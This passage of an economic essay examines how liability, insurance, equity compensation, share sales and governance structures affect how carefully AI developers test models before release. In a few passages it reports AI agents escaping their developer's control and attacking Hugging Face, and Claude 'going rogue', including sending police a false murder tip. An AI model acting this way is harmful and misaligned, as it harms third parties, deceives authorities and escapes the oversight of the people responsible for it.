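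For a catastrophe, k would almost certainly be small. Anthropic told investors that its current policies may not be sufficient (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*) and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover such an incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in filings for investors, so these warnings alone prove little. But they fit Trout's estimate that no company of any kind has more than about $20 billion of cover in total.

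A developer without insurance may still be able to pay a large judgment. In 2025 Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt OpenAI, and was only somewhat more hopeful about Anthropic. Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand, so it could pay a $50 billion judgment that no group of insurers would have covered. The payment could still badly strain its finances, since Mowshowitz says it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power.

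Insurers have been withdrawing cover during 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report that regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for such exclusions by April. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes insurers adding similar exclusions to cyber policies and to policies that cover technology companies' professional mistakes.

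Most of the companies that lose cover this way are businesses that use AI. But a business that can't claim on its own policy has more reason to seek the money from the developer. Sellers noted that Anthropic's filing disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. The exclusions could therefore increase developers' liability as well as reduce the share that insurers pay.

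The retreat may not last. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) thought insurers could offer explicit AI cover in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they cooperate on things like incident data and safety standards. Its contributors included staff from Aon and the insurer QBE, and one person each from Anthropic and OpenAI. A policy that paid $5 billion of a $10 billion liability would raise k from 3% to 50%.

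### Whether insurers can make developers more careful

Trout argued that insurance can increase care on balance, even though it weakens the direct incentive from liability. Trout's employer would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance, but Trout completed the research before joining the company, which did not fund it.

Trout thinks that AI developers without insurance take too little care, which leaves insurers room to improve it. The developers are racing for a market in which the winner may take most of the profits. Each pays for its own safety research while rivals share the benefits, and each would suffer if another developer caused an accident that turned the public against AI, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power. Young companies also tend to neglect rare disasters, and the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

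An insurer that covers several AI developers could gain from safety research that no single developer would fund. Trout compared an insurer that covers most of an industry to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the houses around it, which is worth little to the owner but a lot to an insurer that would have to pay for them all. An insurer of AI developers could also demand audits, set safety standards as a condition of cover, and refuse to pay if a developer ignored them.

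Insurance bears most directly on premise 3 by changing when the cost of a possible accident reaches managers. They usually hold a post for a few years, so a rare accident will probably happen under someone else. Trout argued that insurers can correct for this because higher premiums bring future costs forward. Suppose a developer has $5 billion of cover and a 2% chance each year of an accident that uses all of it. A fair premium is $100 million a year, starting now. If better testing would halve the risk, and the insurer reduces the premium to match, an executive can save $50 million in this year's budget. Without insurance, the same executive could skip the testing, leave after three years, and most likely never face an accident or the judgment that follows. The premium could influence even an executive with no shares, if a bonus or promotion depends on the budget.

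This works only if the premium responds to testing, and cyber insurers have struggled to link premiums to security. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) found that these insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires, which often missed important details such as how a company had configured its encryption. Brokers and customers wanted the process to stay quick and unobtrusive, and an insurer that asked for more risked losing business to a competitor. Most insurers set premiums by revenue or industry, so companies that spent more on security often got no discount, which means that m in the earlier notation was close to zero.

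Cyber insurers also had little data, because companies kept many attacks secret. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They didn't always know which safeguards had failed, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes preferred not to record the failures in case the records came up in court. Schwarcz and Wolff concluded that insurers had helped customers limit their liability more than their risk. Both expected AI to be even harder for insurers, since there are fewer incidents to learn from and little agreement about which safeguards work.

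Trout accepted much of this history but thought the record had improved. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, such as asking users for more than a password. Insurers can also attack an AI system themselves to see how it fails, which is far cheaper than testing a nuclear power plant to destruction. Trout also argued that even a crude premium helps, because one based on a company's size still makes it more expensive to deploy AI widely.

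That last reply may be right about how fast the industry grows, but not about the release decision. A developer whose premium is based on revenue owes the same amount whether it tests for four weeks or eight. Launching sooner might raise its revenue and therefore its premium, but only by a fraction of what it earns from the launch. Insurers' staff can be short-sighted too, as Trout conceded, since an underwriter can sell cheap policies now and leave the losses to a successor.

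The best evidence for Trout's view comes from nuclear power, where cover is compulsory and insurers send engineers to inspect the plants. By the 1970s insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) also describes a case in which pressure reached individuals. American nuclear operators own a mutual insurer, which requires them to join an industry safety body. When one operator ignored that body's warnings, the body shared them with the operator's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But nuclear plants also have a strict public regulator, so it is hard to say how much of their safety record is due to insurance.

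Trout does not expect AI insurance to work this way by default. The 2025 article recommends a law requiring developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, and barring them from using captives instead. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) has since proposed a mutual for frontier developers. Dattani co-founded the company that employs Trout.

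Without such a law, insurers have little money at stake, so they can offer only small discounts for care. Suppose an insurer with a $300 million limit could see every test that a developer ran. If the extra month of testing cut the chance of a claim by one percentage point, it would save the insurer $3 million and justify a discount of the same size. That discount hardly matters if the delay costs the developer $60 million. The insurer could also threaten to withdraw cover, which might influence the developer more, because many business customers require their suppliers to have insurance. With a $5 billion limit, the discount could reach $50 million. But if that insurer couldn't see the tests, its cover would reduce the developer's incentive to run them by the same $50 million.

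## Equity pay and what a lawsuit costs an employee

Any liability that insurance doesn't cover lowers the company's value. AI developers pay their staff partly in equity (shares or promises of shares), so staff bear some of that loss. An employee's loss depends on how much equity they have, what kind it is, and whether they still hold it when the harm becomes known.

### Shares, options and stock units

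A share is a fraction of the company, so a liability that takes 1% off the company's value takes 1% off the value of every share. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share on a later date. An option is a right to buy a share at a price the company fixes when it grants the option. Someone with an option to buy at $40 can make $43 when the share is worth $83, and would not use the option if the share fell below $40.

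Most equity vests, which means employees earn it by staying, commonly over four years, and forfeit the rest if they leave early. This adds to the career penalty, R, because a manager who loses her job after an accident also loses her unvested stock, even if the share price barely moves.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they don't trade on a stock market. Some companies therefore arrange tender offers, in which staff can sell shares for cash.

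| What the employee has | What a liability that surfaces later does to it |
|---|---|
| Vested shares | They lose value in proportion, down to zero |
| Unvested stock units | They lose value in the same way, and the employee forfeits them on leaving |
| Options | They lose value while the share is worth more than the option price, and little after that |
| Cash from a tender offer | Nothing, unless the company can take pay back |

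### How much staff own

In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Those 75 account for about $2.25 billion, so the other sellers received an average of roughly $8 million.

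The sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion (RTÉ, *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*, 2025), so $30 million of shares was 0.006% of the company. The employee's 0.01% stake in the running example therefore looks realistic for a well-paid member of staff.

Founders own far more. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a court that his shares were worth roughly $30 billion, about 3.5% of the company at its early 2026 valuation of $852 billion. The $10 billion liability in the running example would cost him about $350 million, and New York's maximum fine for a first violation would cost him $35,000. His larger stake multiplies his losses from a delay as well as from a liability, so it doesn't make him favour caution more than a junior shareholder does.

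### What the copyright settlement took from a $10 million stake

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is the best available test of how a real liability affects an employee's wealth. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025, the month it announced the settlement. The settlement was 0.82% of that valuation, so it cost an employee with a $10 million stake about $82,000.

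The employee's true loss was probably smaller. If insurers paid half of the settlement, the employee lost $41,000. Investors knew about the lawsuit when they agreed on the price, so the valuation may have reflected some of the cost already. Settling may even have raised the value of the shares by removing the risk of a much larger award at trial.

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) notes that this figure is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. Without any dilution, the $10 million stake would have grown to $82 million, a thousand times the loss from the settlement.

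Dilution makes the gain smaller, because each new share reduces the fraction of the company that existing shares represent. In its last private funding round, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a $900 billion valuation (Wilson 2026, *AI liquidity*), so the new investors received about 7% of the company. The stock market offering came to another 8.4% of the shares outstanding (MarketWatch 2026, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*), and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company itself planned to issue nearly all of those shares. Anthropic also issued shares in an earlier round and to its staff. If all of this together cut the employee's fraction by a third, the stake would still have been worth about $55 million at the offer price, and the gain would be more than 500 times the loss from the settlement.

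| Value of the employee's stake | Amount |
|---|---|
| September 2025, at a $183 billion valuation | $10 million |
| Loss from the settlement, if Anthropic paid all of it | $82,000 |
| November 2026, without dilution | $82 million |
| November 2026, if new shares cut the fraction by a third | $55 million |

This comparison doesn't show whether shareholders profited from the use of the books in the lawsuit, because most of the gain would have come whatever Anthropic had done about copyright. An employee deciding how careful to be should ignore gains that don't depend on the decision. After the settlement, shareholders came out ahead on the decision only if using the books added more than 0.82% to the company's value, however much they gained from everything else.

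The size of the gain also makes the loss very hard to notice. Between the two valuations, Anthropic's value rose by an average of about $3 billion a day, so the settlement equaled half a day's growth. Ordinary trading can hide a much larger liability. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 on November 20. That 21% fall took more than $300 billion off the value of the shares outstanding, about thirty times the $10 billion liability in the running example.

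This supports premise 3 only in part. The employee did bear the $82,000 loss, less whatever insurers paid, and $82,000 is more than most Americans earn in a year. But no payslip or share statement would have shown the loss separately. An employee who adds up expected gains and losses would still count it, but one who goes by what they notice probably wouldn't.

### Options and the appetite for risk

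An option holder shares fully in the gains from a risky decision but not in all of the losses. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and an early launch is equally likely to raise the price by $30 or, if there is an accident, to lower it by $40. A shareholder would lose $5 per share on average and should want to wait. Someone with a new option to buy at $100 would gain $30 if the launch went well and lose only the chance to profit from a later rise if it went badly. Leaving that chance aside, the launch is worth an average of $15 per option.

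In *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) compared the stock options in 386 chief executives' pay with their companies' product recalls from 2004 to 2011. All the companies were in industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates. Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more of them. The link was weaker for founders and for chief executives who had been in the job longer.

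The study is unusually relevant because it concerns safety directly, but it can't show that the options caused the recalls. Boards didn't grant options at random, and a company that wants fast growth may both pay in options and rush its products. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of dangerous products, since a careful company may recall something that a careless one would keep selling. The link between options and recalls was weaker among founders, so the result may apply less to Anthropic and OpenAI, where founders still hold senior posts.

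The kind of equity AI developers' staff hold also limits the effect. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's 2024 tender offer was for people who had received restricted stock units more than two years earlier. Those units lose value as shares do. An option also behaves much like a share once the company has grown a lot. If a share is worth $83, an early employee with an option to buy at $1 has nearly as much to lose as a shareholder. The incentive to gamble is strongest for someone who has just received options at today's price.

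Shares have a floor too. If a disaster would leave the company judgment-proof, every shareholder is in a position similar to an option holder's.

### Selling before the harm comes to light

An employee who sells shares before anyone knows about the harm avoids the liability on those shares. The same employee may still lose money from a delay, if missing a launch lowers the price in the next tender offer. The size of a stake is irrelevant when it scales both losses equally, which is no longer true once an early sale has removed only the liability.

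In the running example, an uninsured company's shareholder who keeps everything should accept a delay that costs the company up to $100 million. Let f be the fraction of the stake that the employee expects to sell after a delay would have affected the price but before an accident would. The most expensive delay the employee should then accept is

(1 − f) × (1 − k) × $100 million

If an employee sells 60% of their shares (f = 60%) and there is no insurance, the limit is $40 million. The limit is the same for an employee who keeps all their shares if an insurer pays 60% of the liability and ignores testing when it sets the premium. If such an insurer instead pays half the liability, it halves the limit for both employees, from $100 million to $50 million for the one who keeps everything and from $40 million to $20 million for the one who sells 60%.

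If the people buying the shares could see the safety test results, they would pay less for shares in a careless developer, and the seller would bear the expected liability cost. Investors in a tender offer usually see little of a company's safety testing, so they resemble an insurer that charges everyone the same premium.

OpenAI's tender offer of August 2026 shows how employees can sell shares before a lawsuit is filed. The company bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at an $852 billion valuation, the same as in its March funding round, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. This was a few weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and three months before California sued over the attack. If the state wins, the judgment will not reduce what staff received for the shares they sold in August.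 The company had been preparing the offer since March, so there is no sign that anyone timed it around the attack.

OpenAI had previously brought in outside investors to buy staff shares, but this time it used its own money. The remaining shareholders therefore took on the sellers' part of any future liability. The purchase also left the company with $7 billion less to pay a judgment, more than 20 times the insurance cover it had reportedly arranged a year earlier.

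Tender offers are now frequent. Wilson, citing figures in The Information, reported that by mid-June 2026 OpenAI had held at least eight in five years, paying its employees more than $9 billion. In the October 2025 sale, each employee could sell up to $30 million in shares, three times the previous limit, but only shares they had held for at least two years. According to Tech Brew's *The AI lottery is paying out early*, some people who reached the limit put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity, so the charities bear the loss if the shares later fall in value.

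Many employees choose to keep their shares, though. Anthropic arranged a staff sale in early 2026, but staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors reportedly wanted to buy. 金融界 suggested that some preferred to wait for the stock market listing. They had good reason to wait. Anthropic's first buyback, in May 2025, followed a funding round that valued the company at $58 billion, and it was worth about 26 times as much when it listed. Anyone who sold in that buyback avoided their part of the copyright settlement but missed that growth. As long as staff expect growth like this, many will choose to stay exposed to liability.

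### When Anthropic's staff can sell

Insiders at a newly listed company usually have to wait before they can sell shares, under an agreement called a lock-up. Anthropic's lock-up, however, allowed directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, to sell up to about 315 million shares from the first day of trading. These shares were worth $26 billion at the offer price, nearly four times OpenAI's August buyback. It isn't yet known how many they sold.

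EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that this allowance was capped at 10% of the group's locked-up securities. That implies the group had about 3.2 billion shares, options and stock units, worth roughly $260 billion at the offer price before subtracting what holders must pay to exercise their options. Anthropic's current and former staff therefore still have a great deal to lose from a liability.

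More shares will be released from the lock-up on four dates between December 15, 2026 and February 2, 2027, and another 1.7 billion after Anthropic publishes its annual results. These releases also cover other shareholders. By then, about a fifth of the 15.5 billion locked-up shares will be free to trade, and the rest will follow in stages over the next year. The lock-up will therefore keep many people exposed to an accident in the next few months, but not to one that results from a decision they make now and comes to light in 2029.

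A listing can also make staff lose money sooner. Traders can react within minutes to news of an accident, so the value of employees' shares may fall long before any court decides who has to pay. To avoid the loss, an employee has to sell before the public learns of the harm, and insider trading law forbids selling based on secret information about it. The law is less clear about a sale by an engineer who is only uneasy about how quickly the company tests its models.

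### What bankers had cashed out before their firms failed

*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) adds up what the top five executives at each of two investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, took out of their firms between 2000 and 2008, when both collapsed. The Bear Stearns team received about $1.4 billion, roughly $1.1 billion of it from selling shares. The Lehman team received about $1 billion, roughly $850 million of it from selling shares. The rest came from cash bonuses.

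Both executive teams lost heavily on the shares they still owned. But over the whole period each team had received more than its holdings were worth in 2000, so the executives came out ahead while long-term shareholders lost nearly everything. Bebchuk and colleagues argued that this pay gave the executives a reason to take excessive risks, though they didn't claim to have shown that it caused those risks. They also argued that the executives' losses at the end didn't rule out that possibility.

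*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011), a broader study of banks, gives less support to the idea that executives sell out in time. It found that chief executives generally didn't reduce their shareholdings ahead of the crisis and suffered very large losses. Banks that paid more in options did no worse than others. Banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to shareholders' did no better, and by some measures did worse. If those chief executives had seen the danger, many would presumably have sold. The prospect of a loss can't make people careful about a risk they don't believe in, and an AI developer's staff could be just as wrong about what their tests have missed.

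### Hitting the number

Shareholders of a listed company care about its next set of results, so managers who own shares have a reason to protect those results even if safety suffers. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) tested whether such pressure harms workers. It combined injury records from individual American workplaces with stock analysts' profit forecasts for the companies that owned them. In years when a company met or only just beat the forecast, about one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness, compared with one in 27 in other years.

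Injuries were more common at companies that narrowly met the forecast than at those that missed it or beat it easily. If struggling companies were simply more dangerous, the ones that missed should have had the most injuries. Caskey and Ozel also found heavier workloads and unusually large cuts in discretionary spending at the companies that narrowly met the forecast, which suggests how the injuries came about. They didn't isolate the effect of share ownership, so the managers may have feared for their bonuses or jobs rather than the value of their shares.

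The link between narrowly meeting forecasts and injuries was stronger where premiums for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured staff, responded less to a company's claims. Managers under pressure seem to have neglected safety more where injuries raised premiums less, which is evidence against the conclusion that insurance hardly matters. But serious AI accidents may be too rare to affect premiums within a few years, as workplace injuries do.

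Anthropic will now publish results regularly, and its managers will face forecasts of this kind. Delaying a launch by four weeks near the end of a quarter could move a large customer's first payment into the next quarter, so a team might feel pressure to launch even if the delay would cost the company little in the long run.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

One proposal is to stop giving equity to risk evaluators, the staff who judge whether a model is safe to build or release. An evaluator with a $10 million stake loses $200,000 if their warning lowers the company's value by 2%. The prospect of that loss gives them a strong reason to decide that odd test results are harmless, even if they don't intend to hide anything. Paying them entirely in cash would remove that conflict of interest.

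Paying evaluators in cash would also remove their exposure to liability. With s at zero, the model of one person's choice includes only the career penalty and the personal cost of effort, so neither a lawsuit nor the company's insurance would directly affect an evaluator's wealth. Supporters of cash pay in effect assume that evaluators will be more careful with no financial stake than with one that rewards both safety and speed. That seems plausible when a delay is expensive, because the stake then favours speed. But when a delay is cheap and the possible liability is large, the stake favours testing, and removing it could make an evaluator less careful.

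The main objection to paying evaluators in cash instead of equity is that a stake in the company makes their warnings more credible. Executives know that someone who gives up $200,000 to raise an alarm probably means it. Colleagues may also see evaluators who are paid like everyone else as part of the team, and listen to them more readily than to separate inspectors with nothing to lose. Supporters of cash pay reply that a company should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, and shouldn't judge a risk estimate by how much money the evaluator gave up to make it. Defenders of equity pay can accept this as an ideal and still doubt that any developer works that way.

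The disagreement depends on how executives respond to warnings. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 1,000 planned releases are dangerous. Evaluators paid in cash warn about 18 of them but also about 98 safe ones, so only 16% of their warnings are right. Evaluators with equity speak up only when they are nearly sure, and warn about 12 dangerous releases and 10 safe ones, so 55% of their warnings are right. If executives stop a release only when a warning is more likely right than wrong, the evaluators with equity prevent 12 dangerous releases and those paid in cash prevent none. If executives investigate every warning properly, the evaluators paid in cash prevent 18, compared with 12 for those with equity.

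Equity therefore helps most when a company tends to ignore its evaluators, and cash when it listens to them. An equity stake can also add weight to a warning only if the evaluator gives one. In the example, evaluators with equity say nothing about eight dangerous releases, which go ahead because executives have no warning to act on.

OpenAI could afford to pay its evaluators in cash instead of equity. If 50 evaluators each receive $600,000 a year in equity, replacing it would cost $30 million a year, less than half a percent of what the company spent on its August buyback. Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder, because an engineer who notices something odd while training a model may do more for safety than someone with "risk" in their job title. Paying evaluators in cash might well make their reports more candid, but the executives who read those reports and choose the release date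 would keep their shares. Someone like Brockman would still have $30 billion that depends on the company's value.

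## Whether investors press for more safety

Executives who own shares also answer to other shareholders, who might insist on safety even when the executives would not. For a company's liability to affect a release date this way, four things have to happen:

1. The possible liability lowers what the company is worth.
2. Investors notice, so the share price falls or new funding becomes more expensive.
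3. Some investor has the votes, board seat or money to make demands.
4. That investor demands more care, and not a faster launch.

The first step is sound, but the amounts are tiny. In the running example, skipping the extra month of testing adds $100 million to the company's expected liability. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed, at $83 a share. For a company with that value and share price, the added liability is about half a cent per share. The full $10 billion liability from an accident would cost 55 cents per share.

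Ordinary price swings would hide a half-cent change in the share price, even if every investor had read the test results. Anthropic's shares reached $114.99 on their first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and fell to five cents above the offer price on the second (The Wall Street Journal, *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut*, 2026). Investors would have much more reason to react if an accident also drove away the company's customers.

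### What misconduct costs beyond the legal penalty

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that American authorities pursued between 1978 and 2002 for misstating their accounts. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value when the news came out. Part of that loss corrected share prices that the false accounts had inflated. Karpoff and colleagues subtracted that correction and the expected legal penalties, and treated the rest as lost reputation, meaning lower sales and more expensive contracts and financing.

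For a company worth $1 billion before the news, the average loss would be $380 million. About $93 million of this is the correction, $33 million is legal penalties, and $253 million is lost reputation, which is more than seven and a half times the legal penalties.

This method counts anything the other two categories miss as reputation loss, including any overreaction by investors, and it covers only companies that got caught. But the paper also found that reputation losses were larger for companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are understandings that no court would enforce. This suggests that AI developers could be vulnerable, because customers who can't tell how long a developer tested its model have to rely on such understandings.

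False accounts, however, harm investors, who set the share price. The results look different when the victims have no dealings with the company. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties, which leaves little or no reputation loss. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied penalties announced by British financial regulators and found reputation losses of nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but none when it had harmed third parties. Cheated customers can leave or demand a lower price, which people living downstream of a factory can't do if they never bought anything from it.

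Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, argued that even record fines seldom affect a company's share price. This is consistent with the large losses after false accounts, because investors usually learn of misconduct long before a court or regulator sets the fine, and the price has already fallen by then. Coffee also accepted that a company's reputation loss often exceeds its fine.

Insurance matters more when an accident harms strangers than when it harms customers. If the accident in the running example harms strangers and costs the company only the liability, the extra month of testing saves $100 million. Insurance that pays half the liability regardless of how much the company tests cuts this to $50 million. If the accident harms customers and the company also loses 7.5 times the liability in reputation, the month saves $850 million, and the same insurance cuts this only to $800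 million.

The ratio of 7.5 is only a rough guide here, because legal penalties in the accounting cases averaged $23.5 million and the ratio may not hold for a liability hundreds of times larger. Still, insurance weakens the incentive for safety most when the victims are strangers to the company, because the company then has little to lose apart from the liability.

### Customers or strangers

AI accidents can harm customers or strangers. A chatbot harms a customer when it gives a business false answers, or when it contributes to a user's death, as several lawsuits against OpenAI allege. The authors in Anthropic's copyright case were strangers. Most victims of the worst accidents would be strangers too, for example if someone used a model to attack a power grid. Nolan quoted Anthropic's warning to investors that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without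 human intervention."

The attack on Hugging Face has features of both groups. Hugging Face was not attacked as a customer of OpenAI, so the harm resembles pollution. But pollution from a steelworks gives buyers no reason to doubt the quality of its steel, whereas agents that escape their developer's control give customers a reason to worry about using similar agents on their own systems. A developer could therefore lose customers after harming a stranger, if the accident reveals a fault in a product they buy.

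OpenAI's valuation suggests that investors did not expect a large loss of this kind. The valuation in the August buyback, a few weeks after the attack, was the same as in March, and by early November it had risen 47%. It might have risen more without the attack, since OpenAI had hoped for a higher valuation, but there is no evidence that the attack caused the shortfall. California sued only after the November figure was public.

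OpenAI has no public share price that could have reacted to the lawsuit. It filed confidentially in June for a stock market listing (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*) but has since postponed the listing to 2027.

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly only since November 19. Before that, the company disclosed a series of incidents in which Claude went rogue. In one, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. On the second day they fell more than 10% at one point, which Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, linked to a wider sell-off in AI shares,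 not to an accident or a lawsuit.

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell after an earlier AI error. In February 2023 its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day, Reuters reported at the time. The error hurt nobody, and investors seem to have worried mainly that Google was falling behind Microsoft. Pressure from investors with that worry would push a company to release its next model sooner.

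### Who has the votes

A falling share price changes what a developer does only if someone responds to it, and ordinary shareholders at the leading American developers have little power to make managers respond.

Anthropic's listed Class A shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote in total, because the founders' special Class F share carries the rest. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Class A holders generally can't affect any vote "regardless of how they vote." But if most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes follow the public's votes. The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it.

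Investors had slightly more formal power before the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), holders of preferred stock, the kind that private investors usually buy, elected one of the seven directors, and the trust elected four.

The founders lose money when the share price falls. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. A $10 billion liability would take about $130 million off each founder's holding. But each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, so most of that loss would eventually fall on charities. The founders can give shares away without losing control, because the Class F share keeps its votes however few other shares they own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's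 $42bn chip notes*.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the company, and the foundation's safety committee can veto safety-related decisions. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried expressed doubts about this arrangement, saying that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had selected the current board himself. Nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, so largely the same people oversee the business and can veto a release.

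The founders of Alphabet and Meta own shares with ten votes each. These shares also carry a financial stake in the company, so the founders can't give away all of that stake and keep their votes.

| Developer | Who has control | What a fall in the company's value costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust that elects most directors, and seven founders with 50.1% of general votes | Nothing for the trustees; billions for the founders if the fall is large |
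| OpenAI | A foundation that appoints every director | The foundation's own stake loses value, but that money is for charity |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have long held more than half the votes | Their own shares lose value |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds more than half the votes | His own shares lose value |

Investors have accepted such terms at many companies. According to figures Lichtenberg cited, 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Large investors have opposed the practice for years, but they also want to own the technology companies that use it.

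### Guardians without a financial stake

Anthropic's trustees can press for safety without being prompted by investors. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. The trustees can support the extra month of testing even if it costs shareholders more than $100 million. But if they do so because they want to protect the public, the company's liability and insurance have little influence on their decision.

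It is uncertain how hard the trustees will press for more safety. The four current members include a former chair of the Federal Reserve and the head of a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines what happens when the guardians of a company's mission can overrule its investors. Critics usually say these guardians do too little for the mission, because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter argue that they can also do too much. Their main AI example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, apparently in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, so the board took him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed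 him left. Several of the researchers who cared most about safety later left too.

One failed dismissal is weak evidence of how people with money at stake would react to a four-week delay, which would threaten much less of the company's value. But the episode shows that they can overcome a board they have no power to elect if the company needs them to function. Here they used that power against directors who were worried about safety.

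In May 2026 Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic's trust was less likely to provoke such a crisis, because a large majority of stockholders could end the trust. Fried expected the trustees to back off if investors strongly objected to their plans. The stockholders' power to end the trust would also discourage trustees from insisting on an expensive delay. By Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees have held the power to overrule the trust since the listing.

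### What investors ask for in return for money

An investor without votes can still refuse to provide more money. Fried and Reiter cited work by the legal scholar Gad Weiss suggesting that venture capitalists, who fund young companies in stages, may use the next round of funding to press them to make safety a lower priority. Weiss made a similar point about large technology companies that invest in AI start-ups.

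Anthropic's contracts show some of the conditions its backers have set. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and other terms depend on how many chips arrive. Much of the text is blacked out, including the revenue targets, so the contracts may contain safety conditions that outsiders can't see. The visible conditions favour speed, because a four-week delay postpones revenue and could make a target harder to reach.

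Anthropic doesn't urgently need to please new investors, since it already had plenty of cash and raised another $81.3 billion by listing. But its commitments to buy computing power are much larger, so it may well return to investors if revenue grows more slowly than it hopes. If its share price were 1% lower at that point, raising $80 billion would require issuing extra shares worth about $800 million at the earlier price. That is a real cost, but falling behind a rival could lower the price by far more than 1%.

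### Investors who own several developers

An investor with stakes in several developers has more reason to favour caution. Suppose waiting the extra month would cost a developer $150 million, of which $120 million is business that goes to a rival. Someone who owns shares only in the developer should want to launch, because waiting saves only $100 million in expected liability. Someone who owns the same fraction of the developer and the rival should want to wait, because the $120 million moves from one of their holdings to the other and the two companies together lose only $30 million.

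The case for waiting is stronger if an accident would turn the public against AI in general. Suppose it would also take $50 billion off the value of other developers. Cutting the chance of an accident by one percentage point would then save $500 million of their expected value, which benefits an investor who also holds their shares. Insurance against liability for the accident hardly changes that benefit.

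But owning shares in several developers can also make an investor care less about accidents. If customers respond to an accident by switching to a rival the investor also owns, gains on the rival offset part of the loss. The investor therefore has more reason to favour caution if the public would blame the whole industry for an accident rather than one company.

Many people will soon own shares in several AI developers through index funds, which buy shares in nearly every large company. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reported that these funds and Americans' retirement plans are likely to hold Anthropic over time. Both already hold Alphabet and Meta. In theory, the fund and plan managers should worry about the whole industry's reputation.

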